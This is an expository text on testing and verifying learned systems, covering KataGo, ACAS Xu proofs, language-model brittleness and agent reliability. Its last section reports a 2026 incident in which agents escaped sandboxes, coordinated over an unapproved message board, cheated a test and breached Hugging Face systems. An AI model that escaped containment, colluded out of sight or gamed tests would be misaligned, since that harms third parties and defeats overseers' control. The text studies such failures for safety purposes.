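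The weakness leaves some trace inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network's internal values were similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, but a few groups of values differed sharply in the next layer. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same groups. Researchers may eventually be able to use such traces to guide repairs, but they would also need to know what the values should be.

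Another weakness looks more like an ordinary programming mistake. Tseng and colleagues trained an opponent that won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, at 512 visits, by exploiting a rule that forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason and then be unable to recapture because of the rule. The network's input includes the rule and a list of the moves it forbids, but KataGo's developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's estimates in these positions. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so his best guess is that the network learned to ignore it in positions of this shape. In written code, a programmer could find where the check for the rule was missing and add it.

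A hand-written rule permanently fixed one of KataGo's failures. The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule outside the network that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and that opponent then lost all of its next 1,000 games. The rule works because a short program can check exactly when passing is safe. A similar rule for rings would have to determine which rings are in danger, and KataGo relies on its network to judge that.

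## Proving properties of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Researchers looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training one opponent after another, but failing to find a weakness never proved that none remained. With a much smaller network, researchers can sometimes prove that no input in a whole region causes a failure. Many have practiced such proofs on the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid colliding with other aircraft.

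### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five advisories about once a second. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can keep its course. The other four tell it to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

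The designers first stored the system's decisions in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a grid of 120 million combinations of these quantities, with a score for each advisory at every grid point. The system finds the point nearest to the sensor readings and picks the advisory with the best score. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on aircraft, so they trained a 2.4-megabyte network to approximate it. That network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until height separation is lost. In the version that most researchers study, each network has five inputs, 300 units in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five outputs,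 one score per advisory.

A computer that checks a million grid points a second can check the whole table in two minutes, because the table gives every possible sensor reading the advisory of one of its 120 million grid points. A network can give a different answer for every combination of its inputs, and five 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Checking the network at the grid points does not show what it does between them. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks did about as well as the table, with near mid-air collisions in 1.45 encounters per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. But Julian and colleagues warned that simulations could not guarantee correct behavior in every state.

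### Proof by cases

Each unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When the sum of its weighted inputs is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and outputs the sum. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, as simple as the one for a beam's sag. The network is therefore made of linear pieces that join at their edges.

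Consider a network with one input, x, and two units. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 − x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 3 for any x between −1 and 2:

1. Bound each unit separately. The first is at most 2, when x is 2, and the second is at most 2, when x is −1. The sum is therefore at most 4, which is not good enough. The bound is loose because no single x makes both units large.
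2. Suppose the first unit is off. Then x is between −1 and 0, so 1 − x is at least 1 and the second unit must be on. The output is 1 − x, which is at most 2.
3. Suppose the first unit is on. Then x is between 0 and 2, so the first unit is at most 2 and the second at most 1. The sum is at most 3.

The two cases cover every x in the range, so the proof is complete without splitting on the second unit. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 1.5, further splitting would have led to the piece where only the first unit is on, where the output is x and x = 2 is a counterexample. Listing all the pieces also gives the network's exact sensitivity bound. The output is 1 − x up to x = 0, 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and x after that, so it never changes faster than its input.

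A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver, *Reluplex*, that avoids most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The solver may temporarily give a unit an output that doesn't match its input and repair the mismatch later. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every unit, and after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often fixed all the others. With a limit of four hours for each of eight simple questions about these networks, the best of five existing solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each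 within 93 seconds.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues then tested ten more realistic properties, including these six:

| Situation | Required behavior | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
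| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Always "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Loss of height separation far off | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Same, with the intruder behind and "weak left" as the previous advisory | Only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

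The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this kind of disagreement, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so they would then have to repeat every proof about that network.

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. Katz and colleagues later decided that this behavior was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory. The error was therefore in the requirement, and Leveson considers such errors the main cause of software accidents.

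The proofs are also narrow. For the approaching intruder, the proof covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying almost directly at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make any difference. The proof shows that the networks detect an extreme danger. Showing that the drone avoids collisions would require a proof about a series of advisories and the resulting flight, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

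### Networks, programs and tables

Within the regions they cover, these proofs rule out a spike in the network's output between two tested inputs, as the law of elasticity does for a beam's response, so nobody has to interpolate. Unlike randomized smoothing, they don't depend on statistical confidence.

A small network also suits this kind of proof better than much ordinary software, and one with 13,000 weights can be easier to verify than a few thousand lines of code. The network performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input, then stops. It has no loops whose length depends on the data, and the only past information given to ACAS Xu's networks is the previous advisory. The failure at AT&T depended on what a processor had stored when a message arrived, and Patriot's error built up over 100 hours. Neither could happen inside one of these networks, although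 both could happen in the software around it.

But the advantage comes from the network's simple structure, and a program can have a simple structure too. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the advisories in the table without approximation. A binary decision diagram branches on the value of each input bit it tests and merges branches that lead to the same answers. This shrank each of the five parts of the table from 944 megabytes to less than 3. The resulting program has about 1.5 million lines of automatically generated C code, and the researchers tested it on every entry in the table. To check a property, a computer combines the diagram with another that describes the forbidden cases, and the property holds if nothing satisfies both.

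This is strong evidence that a program with many states can sometimes be tested completely. The table has few enough entries to list, and neighboring entries usually give the same advisory, which keeps the diagram small. But the diagrams store only the best-scoring advisory, so unlike the networks, they can't combine scores when there are several intruders.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the table. Where the table's advisory was a turn, the networks gave the same advisory in only 57 to 70 percent of cases. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent for their original large network. Part of the gap may come from the choice of table, since Boniol and colleagues used one with almost four times as many entries as the one Julian and colleagues describe. Some properties from the Reluplex study fail on the table itself, but these failures do not necessarily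 contradict the proofs. For example, the rule that a near intruder on the left requires "strong right" holds in the part of the table that the Reluplex proof covers, and fails only after a previous right turn.

### Where the advisory changes

The five scores change continuously with the sensor readings, but the advisory changes abruptly at boundaries where two scores tie for best, as a photograph's label can switch from "dog" to "cat". A proof can show that a given region contains no such boundaries, but it can't rule them out everywhere.

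The jump is often harmless because either advisory would be safe. It becomes a problem when the advisory switches back and forth. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, the system reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1 percent of encounters when it used the final networks and 2.7 percent when it used the table.

The table penalizes "clear of conflict" if the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight courses, so that the warning does not end too early. The penalty starts abruptly, so the table's scores also contain a jump, which the networks reproduced badly because they can only represent continuous functions. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code apply it to the networks' scores afterwards. That made the networks more accurate, but a proof about such a network alone no longer covers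 the score that the drone acts on.

Katz and colleagues also wanted to show that small input changes never cause large score changes anywhere in the input space. To check this, the solver has to compare two copies of the network with slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of units, and in 2017 the solver could do it only for small networks.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Each of these proofs needs an input region and a required output stated in numbers. These are unusually easy to state for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write down which combinations of 150,528 pixel values show a pedestrian, so researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove only that the label, right or wrong, stays the same for all pictures very close to a chosen one. Parnas objected that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. His objection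 is stronger for learned networks, since people often train a network because they cannot write the specification.

### The rounding gap

A solver may prove a property of a network in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds after every step, so even the order of the steps can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

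Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on a solver that claimed to give exact answers about image classifiers:

1. They took a picture that the solver had declared safe, meaning that no permitted change would alter its label, and darkened it until it was almost unsafe. At one brightness the solver still declared it safe, and at a brightness about a ten-millionth lower it did not.
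2. They had the solver find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label.
3. They added random changes of at most two ten-millionths to the pixels, keeping those that helped, until the program running the network gave a different label.

They tried this on 64 pictures and five ways of running the network, 320 cases in all, and in 82 of them found pictures that contradicted the solver. The fastest method, which also rounds most coarsely, failed in half of its cases.

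An ordinary picture would hardly ever land on one of these errors, because they lie at the very edge of the region that the solver had reported as safe. But the solver was supposed to have ruled them out, and an attacker can look for them. Proving a slightly larger region than necessary would leave a margin for error, like the one an engineer allows in a beam. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because nobody has proved how large the margin must be, and because an attacker who supplies the network can design it to magnify rounding errors. They built such a network and used it to make the attack work on a second solver, where it had failed with ordinary networks.

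Katz and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap in their own work. Reluplex also rounds, and although it regularly measures the accumulated error, they wrote that this does not guarantee a correct result. A solver can allow for the worst possible rounding at every step, but its proof then holds only for one way of running the network, and a new chip or a faster library may invalidate it. Engineers can also restrict the weights and the values inside the network to multiples of fixed steps, so that the computer can calculate exactly. This makes the proof more reliable by making the network less continuous and more like an ordinary digital program.

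Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only approximately. One tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, the organizers run the network on the counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and the counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions for a violation exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still come out differently on another system.

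### The scale of verification in 2026

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each unit can be on or off, so adding ten units can multiply the number of cases by 1,024. In practice, the time depends heavily on the region of inputs being checked. If the region is so small that nearly every unit stays on or stays off throughout it, few units need to be split into separate cases.

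Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Eight teams had entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 tools faced 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The time limit for the standard ACAS Xu questions averaged less than two minutes per question, on a rented computer with at most one graphics processor, whereas some of the Reluplex proofs had taken many hours. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. There were only 18 questions about it, with an average limit of 20 minutes. For larger networks, some tools offer a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

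The questions have also become more varied. A new format lets people ask about several copies of a network at once, as Katz and colleagues needed to do for their general sensitivity bound. One new set of ACAS Xu questions concerns monotonicity, the property that Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra used to interpolate between tests of ordinary programs. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can analyze a network together with the vehicle it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

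These tools are ordinary programs and can have faults too. Researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI programming assistant Claude Code write the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool gained points overall only if more than about 94 percent of its answers were right. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it. But if every tool wrongly reports a proof, there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

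Aviation regulators are still deciding how to assess learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, with guidance on how companies can establish that a system is trustworthy. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for these rules, builds on earlier guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. A newer EASA draft extends that guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. A drone that followed ACAS Xu's advisories without a pilot's approval would probably belong in that category. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the extension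 as a proposal.

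## Language models and the agents built on them

ACAS Xu's networks are small enough to analyze fairly easily, but a language model has billions of weights and takes text instead of a few numbers. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A short ordinary program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-word answer therefore depends on several hundred random draws, and the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

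### Counting possible texts

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that accepts a text of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A word processor has just as many when it opens a file of about 208 kilobytes, which is the size of that text at about 16.6 bits per token.

Language models therefore differ from other software more in how much of the input matters at once than in their number of states. A word processor treats a letter in nearly the same way wherever it appears, much as a 32-bit adder repeats the same cell for each bit, and the failure reports that Kuhn and his colleagues studied suggest that most faults in written programs depend on only a few conditions. A language model's next token can depend on any combination of the earlier ones, so testers have less reason to hope that trying small combinations will expose its failures. This makes the claim that there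 are too many states to test somewhat stronger for language models than for other software, although random testing works as well for them as for any other system.

Text also has no natural measure of similarity. "Pay the invoice" and "Do not pay the invoice" differ by two words but call for opposite actions, while "Please settle the bill" shares only "the" with the first and calls for the same action. A tight limit on how much a model's output can change when a few words change would therefore be a defect, because the model could not respond properly to "not". The arithmetic inside the network is continuous, but nobody can type an input halfway between two tokens. Researchers who want to know whether a correct answer is evidence about similar inputs have to decide which inputs count as similar, and they usually choose different wordings of the same question.

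### Rewording a question

The first large measurements showed that small changes in the format of a prompt, the text a user gives to a model, can greatly change the model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. Across 53 tasks, the best and worst of ten random formats typically differed by about 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four categories, so guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Removing the colons from the labels "passage:" and "answer:" raised the model's accuracy from 4.3 percent to 82.6 percent.

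They also came close to testing interpolation directly. For 24 tasks, they made 7,200 series of three formats, each format differing from the previous one by one small change, and checked whether the middle format's accuracy fell between the other two. It did in about 33 percent of the series, as we would expect if the three accuracies came in random order. If every small change had its own fixed effect, as likely to be good as bad, the figure would be about 50 percent. Some of the disorder may be noise, since they used 250 questions per format and chance can shift such a score by about 3 points.

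The scoring also caused some of this variation. Automatic scoring often requires the expected answer in an exact form, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had a second language model judge whether each answer was right in substance. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across 12 prompt templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Human judges largely agreed with the second model's verdicts, but they found that only 73 percent of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. On the other 27 percent, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, but these differences mostly canceled out in each template's average accuracy.

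Better models still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which now have successors, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The most harmful kind of typing or spacing error lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered their scores by 5.7 and 0.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying them up. According to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), even models trained to follow many kinds of instructions do worse with valid phrasings absent from their training.

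Rewording a question sometimes has no measurable effect on a model's choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one language model to reword 285 questions about whether to protect a living being or an object first, and two others to reject the versions whose meaning had changed. It found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of any of the four models tested on the remaining 262.

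These are all averages over many questions, and they can hide large changes in behavior that is meant to be very rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 requests that a model ought to refuse, had another model reword each one 25 times without trying to trick anyone, and estimated how often several small models would give a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, a model called Phi-4 gave a harmful answer less than once in a million times, but when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it gave one about 19 percent of the time. The second wording was the worst of the 25 versions, and the figure for the original question is a rough estimate. At that rate, someone who tried the original question 10,000 times would have had about a 99 percent chance of never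 seeing a harmful answer.

When testers are measuring average performance, they can interpolate between test cases more reliably for a language model than for most written programs. A program that expects a date in one format may reject or misread another, while a language model can usually handle either. For behavior that should almost never occur, a safe result with one wording is weak evidence that another wording will be safe, and the claim that testers cannot interpolate is about as strong as it is for ordinary software.

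### Removing one weight, or half of them

Researchers have also removed weights from the models instead of changing the questions. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study that removed 30 to 50 percent of language models' weights, without retraining, before performance collapsed at a sharp threshold.

The damage from removing half of a model's weights depends on which half is removed. *Pruner-Zero* (2024) measures the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. After the researchers removed half the weights of a 13-billion-weight model, its perplexity was about 11 if they had chosen the weights by a formula found through automated search, but about 20,000 if they had simply removed the smallest ones. There is also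 a limit to how much pruning a model can tolerate. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) warns that after very heavy pruning, even respectable-looking scores on multiple-choice tests are only lucky guesses.

Engineers also routinely round weights to save memory. A weight rounded to 4 bits can take only 16 values within its group, yet the models remain useful, and Sclar and colleagues ran their largest model this way. Rounding makes some weights slightly too large and others slightly too small, so most of the errors cancel out, as random noise mostly does in an image classifier.

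A few weights are far more important than the rest. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent, its perplexity rose from under 6 to more than 1,200, and it wrote gibberish. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, the average score fell by less than one percentage point.

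They called it a "super weight" and traced how it works. It sits in an early layer, where it multiplies a number that is already large, and later layers carry the enormous result almost unchanged. One effect is to make common words such as "the" less likely. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9 percent. When the researchers removed the weight but restored the enormous number, the model regained about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in another way.

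Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five others they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. This doesn't show that those models lack super weights, because a super weight need not be among the largest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in models made of many sub-networks, called experts, where a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

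Dijkstra argued that storing numbers compactly requires some bits to have large place values, and the super weight is a rough equivalent that nobody designed. It is less of a hidden danger than many faults in written code. Yu and colleagues can find it by running the model once and looking for the spike it causes, and can then keep it exact while rounding the other weights. Damage to it is also usually obvious, whereas AT&T's misplaced "break" went unnoticed for a month. A crude test can still miss much of the damage. In one model that Subramanian and colleagues tested, removing the super weights multiplied the perplexity by about 4,400, but the score on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73 to 61 percent.

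### Training on one narrow task

Developers often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on computer code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then produced insecure code and also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when people asked about unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one version of Qwen, an open model. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

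A change to a written program can also cause trouble far away, as AT&T learned, but the effect has to travel by a route that an engineer can trace, such as shared memory or a message. In a network, the same weights contribute to answers about code and answers about personal problems, and nobody could have shown beforehand that changing the first would affect the second. Similar code also had very different effects depending on its stated purpose, as the comparison with the educational examples showed, which is just as awkward for testers. After fine-tuning a model, a developer therefore can't safely limit new tests to the subject of the fine-tuning. In this respect, learned networks are harder to predict than well-organized programs.

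### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in a million answers will occur about once a day in a service that gives a million answers a day, but few tests would reveal it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

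The randomness that causes this trouble also lets testers measure it. When a written program passes a test, the result usually doesn't show how close the program came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could have given, so a tester can measure how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one, much as engineers could measure the shift in Patriot's range gate while the system was still tracking its target.

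Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict how a model would behave with far more prompts than they had tested:

1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts like those that users will send. For each one, measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities. They show how bad the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000 are.
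3. Fit a curve of the form −log p = C × n⁻ᶜ, where p is the probability for the worst of n prompts, and C and c are constants. On suitable scales this is a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in actual use.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 causes a bad answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁵. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, and on this curve it is multiplied by 5/6 again with every further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore cause a bad answer about once in 15,000 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 3,000.

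Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

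Measuring such small probabilities directly takes many answers, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They altered the model's internal values to make a harmful version, drew answers from that version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the harmful version. For example, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the harmful version once in 10, and that each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely from the original. Of 500 answers from the harmful version, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original instead would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

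They also used their estimates to predict the worst case among prompts they had set aside, and the predictions were close. But the test was easier than real use. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so for nearly every request they set aside, they had probably measured other wordings of the same request. Another language model, which can make mistakes, judged which answers were harmful.

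Both methods assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers did, so they depend on the operational profile as much as any other statistical test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix changes or when an attacker adjusts the prompts after seeing the answers. The line may also bend beyond the tested range. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular phrase, and the phrase is absent from the sample, the ten highest probabilities will not reveal the failure. The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered hundreds of thousands of prompts, while popular services handle billions of requests a day. Still, for a stable population of users, rare failures of a language model are more predictable than those of most written programs, for which a clean test record gives only the 4.6/n bound.

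### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's instructions, such as to open a file or click a button, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step. One different word early on can lead to a different action and result, so two runs of the same task may soon have little in common.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures how often agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard can repeat a success. An agent based on GPT-5 tried each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36 percent, so its results varied between runs on roughly 42 percent. The researchers attribute this variation to randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's approach.

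One success is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Even an agent that succeeds ten times in a row may fail often, since ten successes rule out only failure rates above 37 percent, at 99 percent confidence.

An agent's runs can also differ in ways other than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines separate measures for whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes the same actions to get there, and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent might file an expense claim correctly in all ten runs but delete a folder during one of them, and a test that checked only the claim would record ten successes.

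A written program usually does the same thing every time if its inputs, their timing and its stored data are the same, so repeating a test adds little. An agent's inconsistency makes each test less informative, but it also makes retrying useful. Retrying also helped Ammann and Knight, who reran a program with its radar points shifted slightly. If something could reliably pick out a successful run, ten attempts would raise the GPT-5 agent's success rate to 78 percent. This works for a calculation that a computer can check, but not for sending money, because the failed attempts have already done harm.

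### What contained the Hugging Face incident, and what did not

A language model on its own produces only text, so it does harm through the people who read the text or the computers that run it. An agent that fails can do as much harm as its tools and connections allow. Nothing in the model limits the harm, just as nothing in the Therac-25's program limited the dose, so engineers have to impose limits from outside. They often run agents in sandboxes, which are parts of a computer closed off from the rest, and withhold passwords and internet access.

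Such limits failed at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most important model was an unreleased internal one, and all of them ran with reduced safeguards.

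OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and another group, Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. In a summary of the findings, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel, each from a separate sandbox, and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test.

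OpenAI reports that the models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, so this was a common-mode failure, like the collapse of AT&T's switches. If the 1,200 sandboxes had failed independently, a flaw in one would have released only one agent. Because they shared infrastructure, their number gave little protection. The agents could also exchange messages, so a discovery by one was soon available to the rest.

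AT&T's failure spread only by chance, but an agent that meets a barrier may try one way around it after another. (Computer worms do something similar, but a programmer usually has to supply each method of attack in advance.) A barrier that would almost never fail by accident may therefore fail quickly against such an agent. Designing one is more like designing missile defenses against an intelligent enemy than protecting a machine against random faults. The claim that software has no natural failure limit is thus stronger for capable agents than for most written programs, at least while the agents have any connection to exploit.

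At least one limit outside OpenAI worked, though only after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI found out that its own models had carried out the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials involved revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them. Like the Therac-20's circuits, revocation worked without anyone needing to understand the failure, because a revoked credential is useless whatever an agent intends to do with it.

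People inside OpenAI could have stepped in earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that this behavior began more than two months before the break-in. The failure was therefore less sudden than KataGo's loss of a ring of stones and more like the Patriot failure, which officials could also have foreseen from what they already knew.

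OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. This is plausible, since the agents were running with fewer safeguards, but it is the company's own judgment about safeguards that were not in place. Independent evidence covers only part of what happened. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The version of their report on Redwood Research's website gives a period starting on 26 June, which still leaves out most of the two months of warning signs.

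OpenAI's plan includes tighter network and access controls, stronger confinement for the programs that agents run, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. Most of these measures are software, so agents that are good at finding software flaws may find flaws in them too. Physically disconnecting the test computers from every outside network would be closer to a fuse, because no command can send data without a physical connection, but it would also rule out tests in which the agents need the internet.
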